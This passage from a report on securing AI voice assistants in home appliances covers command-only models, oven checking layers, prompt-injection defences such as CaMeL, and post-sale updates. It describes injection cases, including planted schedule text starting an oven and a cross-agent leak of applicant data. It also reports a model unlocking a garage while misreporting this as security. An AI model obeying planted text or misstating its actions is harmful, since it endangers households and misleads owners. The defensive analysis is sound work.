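*Oído* also weakens an old reason for using fixed phrases. Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez say that cheap chips have in practice been limited to wake words and short command lists. If a $5 part can transcribe any English sentence, a maker who wants people to speak more freely no longer has to send their speech to a server. But the noise results come from the first version, which took several seconds to transcribe speech. The second version is fast but makes more mistakes on clean speech, and the researchers didn't repeat the noise tests on it.

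Simple offline products are already on sale. GearBrain spent several weeks with an Emerson SmartVoice heater that takes more than 40 preset commands after the words "Hey Heater" and needs no Wi-Fi, app or account. HomePage News' *IAI Smarts Emerson SmartVoice Air Fryer Makes Automated Cooking Easier* describes a $129.99 air fryer from the same range with six voice-controlled cooking functions. One model has more than 1,000 preset commands and sets the time and temperature for over 100 foods by name, according to *Emerson SmartVoice 6-1 Air Fryer, 10 Qt* from Dillard's. A count of misheard commands would be more useful to a buyer than the number of presets. A product with no network connection is open to little besides attacks by sound.

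### How well command-only models choose

Trail's accuracy falls as people say less about what they want. It was right on 99.4% of requests that named the room, device and setting in standard wording, 88.5% of full requests in colloquial wording, 81.7% when the person only implied the device, and 70.3% when they stated only a goal. The first two figures matter most for an oven, where the device is never in doubt, but a hub would receive all four kinds of request.

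Masood and colleagues compared Trail with a free-writing model of the same size, trained on the same kind of requests. The free-writing model did slightly better in familiar homes (89.7% against 86.2% overall), but when the researchers changed the homes or the wording, it fell to 69.8% while Trail stayed at 85.3%. The gap was widest when information about what a device could do was missing and the right response was to refuse. Trail refused 88.5% of the time in these cases, and the free-writing model 24.5%. Neither did well in entirely new homes, where both scored a little under 70%.

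The ability to refuse matters most, because a list of valid commands doesn't stop a model from choosing one when it should do nothing. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on two real Home Assistant installations, one in a household and one in an office. Some requests named a device that only the other site had. One small model, Gemma4 E2B, switched something on or off in response to 87.2% of these requests. Another, Qwen3.5 0.8B, avoided wrong commands only because it returned an empty list for every request. Across all the models, 53 of the 70 wrong commands named a real device in the home, so restricting the output to valid names would not have blocked them.

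Larger models did much better, whether local or in the cloud. Gemma4 12B, running locally, got 95.7% of the device-control cases right, and the cloud model Claude Sonnet 5 got 99.1%. In a live test judged by a person, a system using local models for direct commands succeeded in 24 of 26 cases, and one using the cloud model throughout succeeded in 25. The cloud version also made the worst-looking mistake. Told to turn on the living-room lights when the door there opened, it turned on every light in the house. The local versions replied that the room had no door sensor.

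Tuning FunctionGemma for some phone tasks made it worse at others. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026), in *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, tested the version that Google had tuned for seven kinds of task. It scored 90.3% on those and 17.2% on fifteen others, where the untuned model scored 29.3%. The researchers think the tuning had made it too likely to pick familiar functions. After they trained it on the fifteen, it chose the right function every time, and its only remaining errors were in details that a phone could fill in safely. So a very small model can work well on a short, settled list of tasks, but the maker has to retrain it whenever the list grows. The model also needs a way to turn down requests that none of its functions fits. The untuned model scored 73.7 on a standard test of spotting such requests, according to Google DeepMind's *FunctionGemma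 model card*.

Models that run at home are still weakest on vague requests. In *SMH-Bench*, the small model Qwen3.5-9B handled 84% of them correctly in the simplest setting and 40% in the most complex. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model, HomeLLaMA, on commands such as "Let guests in". At full precision it scored between 0.51 and 0.55 on a scale from −1 to 1, ahead of two other local systems but behind the best cloud ones. The score is the number of rightly chosen devices minus the number of wrongly chosen ones, divided by the total chosen, so 0.51 means that about a quarter of the chosen devices were wrong. That error rate is tolerable for lighting but not for deciding which door to open. *AdaHome* (2026) reports that, in designs with complicated reasoning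 steps, some small models can keep looking up what the devices do without ever acting.

### Delay and memory

The delays below don't all measure the same thing, so small differences mean little.

| System | Delay | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-Phrase | Under 1 second; 0.15 seconds | Raspberry Pi 4; Raspberry Pi 5 |
| Drone commands, speech to command | 0.11 seconds | Ordinary processor |
| *Oído*, second version, text only | 0.26 to 0.43 seconds, after a 0.8-second wait for the speaker to finish | $5 chip module with 8 MB of working memory |
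| Trail, after transcription | 0.17 seconds | Workstation graphics card |
| FunctionGemma, tuned by Google | 0.3 seconds to the first piece of output | Samsung S25 Ultra, 551 MB of memory |
| FunctionGemma, retrained by Rezagholizadeh and Samiee | About 13 seconds for a whole request | Pixel 8 Pro |
| HomeLLaMA | Slightly longer than the cloud systems' 5 seconds | Graphics card, under 16 GB of memory |

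The two FunctionGemma results show why developers should time the whole request on the hardware that will go into the product. A request that takes thirteen seconds is no faster than walking over and turning the knob.

Fixed-phrase and speech-to-command designs need little memory, which makes devices cheaper and leaves less hardware to attract an intruder. But a command-only model as capable as Gemma4 12B needs about 6 gigabytes for its parameters alone, at four bits each, so it makes more sense to run it in one hub than in every appliance.

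### When to move to a more general design

These results suggest that makers should start with the least general design, move to a more general one only when it fails at a task people need, and write down every permission the move adds.

The maker first lists the tasks and collects real wordings from the people who will use the product, including children, older people and people with speech difficulties. If a wording fails, the easiest fix is usually to add it to the list or retrain the recogniser. The maker has reason to move to a broader design only if a task still fails after that.

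| Move | A failure that could justify it | Permissions it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons to fixed phrases | Someone can't see or reach the controls | Record a command after the wake word; play recorded phrases |
| Fixed phrases to speech to command | People vary their wording too much to list | None, if it runs on the device |
| Speech to command to a command-only model | People combine requests or leave out the device | Make a transcript; read the list of devices and their current settings; control every device on the list |
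| Command-only model to a general model | People need answers, free text or plans | Speak any sentence; usually send speech to a cloud service; use any memory and accounts the maker connects |

The maker should count wrong actions separately from refusals. Suppose one design completes 95 requests in 100 and refuses the other five, while a second completes 98, refuses one and does the wrong thing once. The second is better for a lamp, but the first is better for an oven, because heating an oven with a plastic tray inside is worse than having to repeat a request.

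Home Assistant lets owners apply a version of the rule to each request. With the "prefer handling commands locally" setting on, the software first checks a request against its fixed sentences and passes it to a language model only if none match. For example, it can handle "turn on the lights" without the model but needs the model for "what's the air quality like now".

This is a sensible arrangement, but the model has its permissions all the time, however rarely anyone uses it. The fallback also needs an open recogniser such as Whisper, because Speech-to-Phrase can't transcribe unlisted sentences for the model. Whisper takes about 8 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, according to Home Assistant's *Set up a fully local voice assistant*. Home Assistant also gives the model the history of commands that the fixed sentences handled, so that it can answer follow-up questions. A family that sends a cloud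 model only one request a week may therefore be sending it a record of other commands too, and access to that record should count as an added permission.

A more general design isn't always riskier, though the rule assumes it is. Gemma4 E2B is far less general than Claude Sonnet 5 but much more likely to operate the wrong device. A maker who moves from fixed phrases to a poor command-only model may get a worse product than one who goes straight to a good general model and limits its output to the same commands. It makes sense to try the five designs in order, but the maker has to choose among them based on the test results.

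Deciding whose needs count is also hard. If one person in a family of four can't remember the phrases, the product doesn't work for that person, even if it works 95% of the time on average. But if the family switches to a more general design, the other three have to live with its extra permissions. Putting that design on the one person's own phone or speaker partly avoids this problem.

The most serious difficulty is that people can't foresee what they will need. A user commenting on Home Assistant's *Speech-to-Phrase brings voice home* expected the system to handle simple commands very well. But the user had soon become frustrated with an earlier system that had similar limits, and wanted unrecognised requests to go to an open recogniser or a language model. Someone who buys an oven at 60 may still have it at 75, with worse eyesight and less patience for exact wording.

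A maker can learn something from failed requests, but recording them would require a new permission. A count of error beeps, stored in the oven and visible to its owner, would show whether the phrases are working without keeping anything anyone said. The maker can also let the oven accept commands from an outside assistant, within the same limits as the knob, and leave this feature off until the owner turns it on. The owner could then add a more general design later, and the maker would not have to put one in every oven now.

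## Confining a general model where one is kept

An owner who connects a general assistant to an oven can still limit the damage the assistant can do. How much work that takes depends partly on where the model runs.

### One model on a hub or one in every appliance

Suppose a home has nine connected devices, and an outsider has a 2% chance (an invented figure) each year of tricking any one model into an unwanted command. If each device has its own model that can control only that device, the outsider has a 17% chance of misusing at least one of them. If a single model on a hub controls all nine, the chance is only 2%, but the outsider can then misuse every device. In this example, a hub makes incidents rarer but larger, and the expected number of misused devices is 0.18 a year either way.

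For maintenance, a hub is a better place for the model than an appliance. Samsung (2026) says people typically keep a home appliance for around 10 years, and gives this as a reason to build strong security into each one. It is also a reason to keep the model out of appliances, since a model in an oven sold today may still be there in 2036, while an owner can replace a $99.99 hub much sooner. The drawback is that a hub may be able both to read the calendar and to open the door.

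A family can avoid that combination by using two models. The one on a phone reads email and messages but can't operate anything in the house. The one on the hub operates the house but can't read email or messages. If an emailed invitation says when guests will arrive, the hub can't look up the time to warm the house beforehand, but someone can read it out to the hub.

A single hub seems the better choice for most homes, provided that a mistake by the hub doesn't give an outsider free use of every appliance. *HearthNet* (2026) describes one way to contain such a mistake. A central component issues short-lived permits that name a device, an operation and the allowed values, and each device's software rejects any command without a valid permit. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026) cites these permits as an example of grading permission by risk. A lamp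 might need no permit, while an oven might need one that expires in five minutes. But if planted text can trick the hub into issuing the permit, the oven also needs its own limits.

### A checking layer for the oven

Those limits belong in a checking layer inside the oven's controller. The better-equipped oven, with 86,400 possible settings, now also has a button marked "ready". Someone presses it after putting food in and closing the door, and opening the door cancels the ready signal.

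Two commands show how the layer works. In the first case, someone has loaded a frozen lasagne, pressed "ready" and told the hub that guests arrive at seven. At 5:40 pm, the hub's model sends a command to bake at 180 degrees for 75 minutes. In the second, a line planted in a school schedule has tricked the same model into sending a command at 3 am. The attacker has read the oven's manual and chosen an unremarkable 200 degrees for two hours.

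| Check | Rule | Lasagne | Planted command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Exactly one mode, one temperature in °C and one number of minutes | Pass | Pass |
| Range | 30 to 250 degrees in fives; 1 to 240 whole minutes | Pass | Pass |
| Combination | No more than an hour above 230 degrees | Pass | Pass |
| Rate | At most three starts an hour; "stop" always works | Pass | Pass |
| State | The door is shut and "ready" is on | Pass | Refuse |
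| Default | Refuse whatever the rules above don't allow | Start heating | Stay off |

The planted command is an ordinary thing to ask of an oven, so it passes the first four checks and fails only the one that depends on what a person did in the kitchen. The "ready" button also lets someone start the oven from work, which the start button described earlier did not. If the lasagne is already in the oven with "ready" on, a planted command can still cook it at the wrong time, but it can't heat a plastic tray that someone put in afterwards.

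Yang (2026), in *Device Context Protocol*, describes a similar layer for small devices. Each device has a list of its commands, with the unit, range and permission for each, and some commands allow a dry run that predicts the result without acting. If a model sends 350 from a Fahrenheit recipe to an oven that takes Celsius, the range check will refuse it. But 200 from a slow-roast recipe, which is about 93 Celsius, would pass as 200 Celsius. Stating the unit in the command list lets the model convert the number, though the layer can't check whether it did.

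Yang tested the checks on 675 commands that five models had produced in response to misleading or hostile requests. The device was a lamp that could set its brightness, write a label and reboot. The models weren't permitted to reboot it, and the layer refused all 138 attempts in the test of that permission. It refused 78% of the commands that came from planted instructions, and the rest were all planted text that a model had copied into the lamp's label. Before Yang added limits on length and characters, the layer had let every such label through. The oven's commands therefore shouldn't have a text field.

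The range and unit checks rejected few commands, mainly because the models had already corrected most of the bad numbers. The checks added no measurable delay. Yang puts them in a program on the hub's side, and the device accepts whatever that program sends, which suits a very cheap lamp. But the device software takes up only 27.6 kilobytes, and an oven has room for a second check of its own.

An oven needs its own rate limit even if the model that controls it has one. *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025) limits its assistant to 20 requests a minute, but still calls for safeguards in the devices that work regardless of what the model outputs.

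Someone also has to write the rules. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a person using an AI agent may have no security expertise, and that existing work doesn't solve the problem of specifying the policy. The maker of an oven can write its rules, but a hub's rules are harder to write because they depend on the home. Home Assistant's built-in interface for language models lets them use only the devices that the owner has exposed to it. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) connected their models to a broader interface because the built-in one excluded all administrative tasks. The broader interface made sense for research on repairing faulty systems, but in an ordinary home it could let a model change the automations that operate the heating.

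### Separating what the model reads from what it does

The checking layer acts on commands after the model has produced them. Other designs prevent planted text from determining the command. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs, all based on the rule that untrusted text must have no way to trigger a consequential action once a model has taken it in. The household examples in the table are new.

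| Pattern | Example in a home | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks a command from a fixed list and never sees the result | Nothing, since the model doesn't read it |
| Plan, then execute | The model decides to read today's calendar and message it to Sam before it sees the calendar | Change what the message says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each email and answers only yes or no to "is this an invoice?" | Make its own email get the wrong answer |
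| Dual model | One model gives orders but never sees outside text; another reads the text but can't give orders | Supply a wrong time or temperature |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program, and ordinary software runs it | Supply wrong values to the program |
| Context minimisation | The software turns a question into a search, then deletes the question before the model answers | Affect the answer, if it is in the search results |

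CaMeL is a working system that combines two models with a program. Someone might ask it to heat the oven for 40 minutes at the temperature in an email from their mother. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the design, this would happen:

1. A planning model sees the request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a program that fetches the email, gets a temperature from it and starts the oven.
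2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns a number.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from.
4. Before each command, the software can apply a fixed policy, such as letting a number from an email set a temperature but never a door code.

If the email contains an instruction to unlock the back door, the door stays locked because the program has no step that unlocks it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses this type of design mathematically and concludes that planted text can't add an action but can make an answer wrong, so the email could still set the oven to 250 degrees. The paper also shows that a plan can leak private information when it chooses between two actions based on an answer that planted text has influenced, unless the software tracks that choice too.

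The protection can fail when one assistant instructs another in ordinary sentences. Peters-Gill and colleagues linked three assistants, each with its own CaMeL protection, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first assistant read the database safely. The second put the result into a message to the third, which treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. A hub that sends sentences to an oven with its own conversational model could fail the same way. The three-field command avoids this because none of its fields can hold a sentence.

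Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a simpler test for designers. Within one session, an assistant should have no more than two of three abilities unless a person or another reliable check supervises it: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating with the outside. A hub that reads emailed schedules, has access to the family's calendar and can open the door has all three.

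Meta's rule is easy to remember but easy to misapply. A designer might reason that a window opener holds no private data, and so let an assistant read strangers' invitations and open windows without supervision. The rule forbids this only if the designer counts the window as a sensitive system. Starting a new session may also fail to remove planted text if the assistant remembers past conversations. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute for it.

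### The cost in completed tasks

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that an assistant with CaMeL completed 77% of the simulated office, banking and travel tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, while one without it completed 84%. With CaMeL, no planted instruction succeeded, but the model had to process nearly three times as much text.

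Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL caused a larger drop in completed tasks in an industrial test with several assistants working together. The share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. In a version of AgentDojo for several assistants, CaMeL cut successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The attacks that still succeeded all crossed from one assistant to another, and a version of CaMeL that keeps instructions and data apart between assistants stopped those too.

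The worst results come from tasks that nobody can plan in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks in which the assistant has to change its plan after reading something, such as a web page that requires it to log in first. The table gives the results for GPT-4o under attack. Progent limits each tool with rules that it updates during the task, and DRIFT starts from a plan but can revise it.

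| Protection | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 27.1% | 0.8% |

A completion rate of zero would rule out CaMeL for a general office assistant. It matters less in a home, because requests like "turn off the lights" and "heat the oven to 180" need no replanning. "Do whatever the school's email asks" does need it, but an assistant that controls the door shouldn't accept that request. Li and colleagues also told the models not to ask the user for confirmation, which excluded one way of handling an unexpected step.

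### Attackers who learn from failure

A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defence works if the attacks were fixed before anyone designed the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used teams of cooperating AI agents to write attacks that worked even on newer models that had looked robust in public tests.

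Checks in ordinary code have held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model, learning from each failure. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result may not apply to a kitchen, because a filter can recognise a known secret more easily than a badly timed oven command.

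Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on part of AgentDojo with a small model. Progent cut successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, but it also cut completed tasks from 45.2% to 27.1%. An attack designed to fool Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They suspect that disguising the attack also made it less persuasive to the assistant. They tried only one kind of adaptive attack, so a better one might succeed more often.

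### Tests with household devices

In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested assistants on household commands. They acted out and filmed scenes in which a smart home might mistake something for a command, such as speech on television, text on a screen or a conversation between two people. Of the 17 clips they scored, 14 called for no action. The other three, which showed two genuine commands and a real fall, did call for action.

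Conventional detectors, which react to a wake word, a body position or a word on a screen, would have acted on all 17 clips, though the researchers worked this out from the scripts and did not run any detectors. The AI models failed to act when they should have. Eight of the nine set-ups took none of the three necessary actions, the other took one, and all nine missed the fall. A system that never acts would have scored 82%, the same as the best set-up. Adding a transcript of the speech made one model worse, and it acted on four of the 14 clips that needed no action.

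Only three clips called for action, so the percentages mean little, and better models might do much better. But the results suggest keeping a simple fall sensor instead of relying on a model that watches a camera. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the sensor raise the alarm and using the model to filter out false alarms. Using the model this way would need care, because six of the nine set-ups blocked the alarm for the real fall and the other three only asked the user about it.

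For a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, *Speaking to the Edge*, Hewitt (2026) built a complete assistant that runs at home. One model turns speech into text, and a second, with 14 billion parameters, turns the text into device settings. A fixed program that Hewitt calls a gatekeeper then checks each setting against a rules file, which lists every device in the home, its settings and the values each setting accepts. Heating, for instance, can be on or off, with a temperature from 14 to 35 degrees in half-degree steps. The gatekeeper rejects anything that isn't in the file.

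For the main test, Hewitt played recorded commands from different people through a laptop to a small microphone unit 40 centimetres away. Some recordings had music, television or household activity in the background. Small lights stood in for the appliances. Of the 390 commands scored, 82% produced the right final result in an average of 2.71 seconds. That time includes a one-second wait to make sure the person had finished speaking. A model half the size got 81% right in an average of 1.98 seconds.

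The gatekeeper stepped in on about 9% of the larger model's commands. Hewitt sorted 35 of the errors it caught:

- 16 used an option the device doesn't have, such as "locked" for a window that can only open and close.
- 12 invented a setting.
- 5 gave a number outside the range, including an air conditioner at 95 degrees.
- 2 invented a device.

A check on numbers alone would have caught only five of them. The test measured the mistakes a model makes without an attacker, not its resistance to one. A result could count as right if the model correctly did nothing after a refusal.

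Hewitt suggests that the gatekeeper could repair near misses, for example by moving an out-of-range number to the nearest allowed value. That may be fine for a lamp. In an oven, the same repair would turn a mistaken 350 into 250 and start heating at full power, so the oven should reject the command instead. Hewitt also notes that people have to maintain the rules by hand, which takes more work as a home gains devices. Makers could help by supplying a rule file with each device.

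### Asking the person first

Asking the user for confirmation may stop a command that is valid but unwanted, but it works badly when the assistant asks too often. One model in *PromptShield Home* asked the user what to do in 82% to 100% of the clips, depending on what information it had. At that rate, a family that makes 20 requests a day would have to answer at least 16 questions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and Meta makes the same point about users who blindly confirm warnings.

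The model in *PromptShield Home* was not consistently cautious. Over five runs on the same 17 clips, it changed its decision on 16 of them.

An assistant should therefore ask for confirmation only before actions that could hurt someone, cost real money or let someone in. A fixed program should write the question, because an attacker got past Google's confirmations by having the model disguise the question. The oven's "ready" button is better, because people press it while they are looking at the food and the oven never has to interrupt them.

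### Switches, cut-offs and network limits

Some limits don't depend on the assistant's software. A switch that physically disconnects the microphone prevents eavesdropping and attacks by sound while the microphone is off, whereas a mute button that only sends a request to the software can fail if the software does. But the owner has to walk over to the switch to turn the microphone back on. A button that connects the microphone only while held down would suit an oven, since the user is usually standing in front of it, but it wouldn't suit someone who can't reach or press the button.

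The oven's thermal cut-off limits temperature but not time, so it won't stop the oven from running at 200 degrees all night. A separate timer circuit could cut the power after four hours, even if the controller has crashed.

The home network can also limit which connections a device makes, a limit the cameras in the Mirai botnet didn't have. In 2019, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published RFC 8520, Manufacturer Usage Description. A device that follows it sends the network the address of a file from its maker. The file lists the connections the device needs, so the router can block all others. An oven's file might list only the maker's server and the hub.

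RFC 8520 works only if the maker's file accurately lists only the connections the device needs and the router supports the standard, which many home routers don't. It also doesn't check what is sent over the connections it allows, so the router treats a planted command that reaches the oven through the hub as normal traffic.

### Talk, valid commands and recordings

None of these limits can check what the device says. Narisetty and colleagues note that a layer that controls actions does not stop planted text from producing a misleading summary, and that CaMeL's designers explicitly excluded this problem. The false message about a bank code, described earlier, would therefore get through. A maker could restrict the loudspeaker to a fixed list of phrases, as on the narrow oven, but that would remove most of the reason for having a general model.

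A valid command can also be the wrong one. Before adding the gatekeeper, Hewitt instructed three models to "prepare for the AI apocalypse". One locked the front door and unlocked the garage, with the explanation that the family might need an escape route. The model that Hewitt later used in the full assistant also unlocked the garage, with a message that it had "enabled security measures to guard the home". A gatekeeper whose rules accept both "locked" and "unlocked" would allow these commands. Separate permissions for locking and unlocking, which SmartThings lacked, would let the assistant lock the garage at any time while requiring a person to unlock it.

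Recordings that leave the home are the hardest to limit, because the model needs the speech before it can produce a command to check. A cloud assistant already has the recording by the time a checking layer blocks a command to start the oven. A network limit doesn't help either, because it has to allow the connection to the cloud service, and the router can't distinguish a cooking request from a private conversation when both are encrypted. Hewitt's assistant kept all speech in the house, but ran on a computer with a 24-gigabyte graphics card. A family without one can use a local fixed-phrase system for simple commands and a microphone that records only while someone holds a button, but any open question they ask a cloud model will still leave the house.

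## Checking what changes after the sale

An owner who has set all these limits can still lose some of them, because manufacturers keep changing connected devices after selling them. A refrigerator that passes a permission check on the day of purchase may have several new permissions a year later.

### Samsung's update of May 2026

On 11 May 2026, Samsung began sending a large software update to Family Hub refrigerators already in American kitchens (Samsung, 2026). Jeong Seung Moon, who heads research and development for its digital appliances, said, "A home appliance's value should not be fixed at the moment of purchase." The last column of the table is inferred from Samsung's descriptions of the features.

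| Addition | What it does | Permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud food recognition, built with Gemini | Identifies more than the 40 foods the refrigerator already knew | Send pictures of the food, or data from them, to a cloud service |
| Conversational Bixby | Turns "make round ice for my drink" into the right setting | Interpret free wording; the settings it controls may be the same as before |
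| Spoken routines | Cools harder whenever it is 90°F or more outside | Get the outdoor temperature; change the cooling when nobody is there |
| Shopping alerts | Warns that a food the family often eats needs replacing | Keep a record of what the family eats |
| Voice ID widgets | Shows a person's calendar and summaries of their sleep and activity | Recognise voices; read calendar and health data |

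Keeping food cold requires none of these, though conversation is one of the milder additions. The sleep summaries are much harder to justify.

Samsung does ask for consent to some of this. Each person has to register an account and accept Bixby's terms before using Voice ID. The small print also limits Gemini to users aged 18 or over, even though children open the appliance several times a day.

### An Echo from 2025 to 2026

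Amazon has changed far more devices. On 28 March 2025, it withdrew a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which had let some Echo speakers process speech themselves. Amazon said it was focusing on privacy tools that work well with generative AI in its cloud. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* reports that the change affected few people, because only three models ever had the setting, and only for US users with their devices set to English. Owners can still tell Amazon not to save recordings, but The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025) reports that this disables personalisation.

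In January 2026, Amazon began switching Prime members' speakers to Alexa+ without asking first (Ticong, *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*, 2026). Owners apparently couldn't refuse in advance, but could go back afterwards by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa Plus" (Android Authority, *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus*, 2026). The complaints about the switch come from Reddit, so they don't show how many homes Amazon switched. But Amazon could switch a very large number, because 97% of the devices it has ever shipped can support Alexa+, according to a company vice-president cited by Stuff.

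Switching from Alexa+ back to the original Alexa doesn't necessarily restore the old settings. According to Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription*, the speaker returns to the original Alexa with Follow-Up Mode turned on, so it keeps listening briefly after each reply to let people make another request without the wake word. Someone who had this mode off before trying Alexa+ therefore ends up with a microphone that records more than it used to, unless they know to turn the mode off again.

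In May, Amazon then extended its shopping assistant to Echo devices. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) gives the example of a customer who talks through a child's science project with an Echo and later asks the shopping app for the supplies. In July, as Mehrotra reported, Amazon introduced a wallet that lets users pay for bookings by voice. A speaker bought for timers and the radio could gain open conversation, a sales assistant and a means of payment in about half a year, so an owner who had listed its permissions at Christmas would have needed a new list by the summer.

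### When the cloud model changes or disappears

If the model runs in the cloud, the maker can replace it without installing anything on the device. Samsung says in its small print that its food recognition models may change from time to time. After a replacement, earlier tests of the assistant's accuracy, refusals and resistance to planted text no longer apply. The new model may well be better, but resistance to planted text varies widely even among one company's models, so the change could make the assistant several times easier or harder to trick.

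Tests of an oven's checking layer remain valid when the model changes, because the layer is in the oven and stays the same. To test the rest of the system, the maker should keep a fixed set of requests, including some that the assistant should refuse, and run them all on each new model before switching to it.

Losing the model altogether is worse. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its $799 talking robot for children, would stop working because its conversation depended on a cloud service. Embodied later offered software that let technically skilled owners run the service on a computer at home. An oven that lost its cloud service in the same way could no longer converse, but it could still cook if the maker had kept a knob for every setting.

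A milder case shows why manual controls matter. *Amazon is taking away this Alexa feature from Echo speakers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Amazon removed voice control of the audio input socket from four older Echo models in October. Amazon said few customers used the feature but didn't explain why it removed it. The socket still works, and owners can switch it in the app.

A device can also lose functions when its maker has done nothing. Amazon's *Deprecated Features* lists tools that Amazon has withdrawn from outside developers, including the Alexa Routines Kit, which ended on 13 May 2026. Amazon offers a replacement, but somebody has to adapt each product to it, and a company that stopped working on a product years ago may not do so.

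### Ten-year appliances and five-year promises

Americans who had recently bought large appliances expected them to last ten years on average, according to Consumer Reports' *How Smart Appliances Could Expose You to Hacking Risks*. Of the 19 appliance brands its researchers checked in 2024, only three told customers how long they would update the software. The best promise, from GE and Fisher & Paykel, was five years from the model's launch or two years from purchase, whichever is longer. Someone who buys an oven four years after its launch is therefore promised only two years of updates, and can expect to use it for another eight years without any promise of a security fix.

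The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, found the same lack of information across a wider range of products in *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024). Staff checked the makers' web pages for 184 connected products, from refrigerators and ovens to phones and door locks. For 163 of them, or 88.6%, they couldn't find how long updates would last. A Google search didn't turn up the answer for 124 of the products. Two pages promised "lifetime" support, but elsewhere on the makers' sites the staff found that support for one device would end in 2028 and that security updates for the other had stopped in 2021. In one search, Google's AI summary mistook the battery life, three to six months, for the support period.

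FTC staff spent no more than three minutes on each page and each search, so a patient buyer would find more. But they took most of their products from lists of recommended devices, and less well-known brands may well disclose less. The FTC warned that manufacturers who don't tell buyers about updates may be breaking US law on warranties and deceptive practices, depending on the facts.

A general assistant in the cloud makes this gap worse in one respect, because it can go on gaining abilities for years after an oven's maker stops updating the oven's software. If the oven accepts the assistant's commands, its checking layer may have to deal with requests that its designers never considered, with nobody left to update the layer.

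### What the rules require

Four sets of rules bear on these problems.

| Rule | Force | Unneeded functions | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for connected consumer products | Voluntary, unless a law or contract adopts it | Makers must disable unused interfaces; they should also limit code to what the device needs and run software with the least privileges necessary | Makers must publish the support period |
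| UK product security regime | Law since April 2024 | No requirement | Makers must state a minimum period for security updates, of any length |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law; full effect from 11 December 2027 | Makers must limit attack surfaces and process only the data that the product's purpose requires | At least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter |
| US Cyber Trust Mark | Voluntary label | Products should use only the interfaces they need to operate | Meant to encourage makers to state a support period |

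The ETSI standard comes closest to Saltzer and Schroeder, since it recommends least privilege by name. It also recommends that devices keep working locally when the network fails, but a maker can meet the standard's mandatory provisions without following either recommendation. The UK made only three of the standard's subjects compulsory: passwords, a contact for reporting faults, and the update period. Its ban on universal default passwords would have stopped Mirai, but it doesn't restrict what an assistant may do.

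UL Solutions, which was leading the administration of the American label, withdrew in December 2025. The label is also voluntary, so even if it succeeds, makers can choose not to apply for it.

The European Union's act is much stronger. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026) confirms that the 2027 date still stands, and gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act's reporting rule has applied since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, even if it sold the product years ago. Flaws found in good-faith testing are exempt, so the DJI vacuum fault would probably not have required a report.

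The act also covers features added after the sale. From December 2027, makers must deliver security updates separately from new functions "where technically feasible", so that owners can get a security fix without accepting a new feature. Owners must also be able to turn off automatic updates. Samsung has announced new security, usability and "intelligence" features for its 2024 appliances as a single round of updates. This is the kind of bundle the rule is meant to separate, though the announcement doesn't prove that owners must take all the features together.

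A new feature can count as a "substantial modification", in which case the maker must check the product against the rules again. An update qualifies if it changes the product's purpose in a way not covered by the original risk assessment, or if it raises the security risk. According to the act's introduction, new features typically widen the attack surface. Products sold before December 2027 are exempt from most of the act unless their makers substantially modify them after that date. If older European refrigerators received an update like Samsung's in 2028, they might therefore come under the full rules.

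These provisions are good, but they have weaknesses when applied to assistants. The right to turn off updates covers software on the device, so the model in the cloud can still change after an owner uses it. The phrase "where technically feasible" also gives makers some room to keep bundling.

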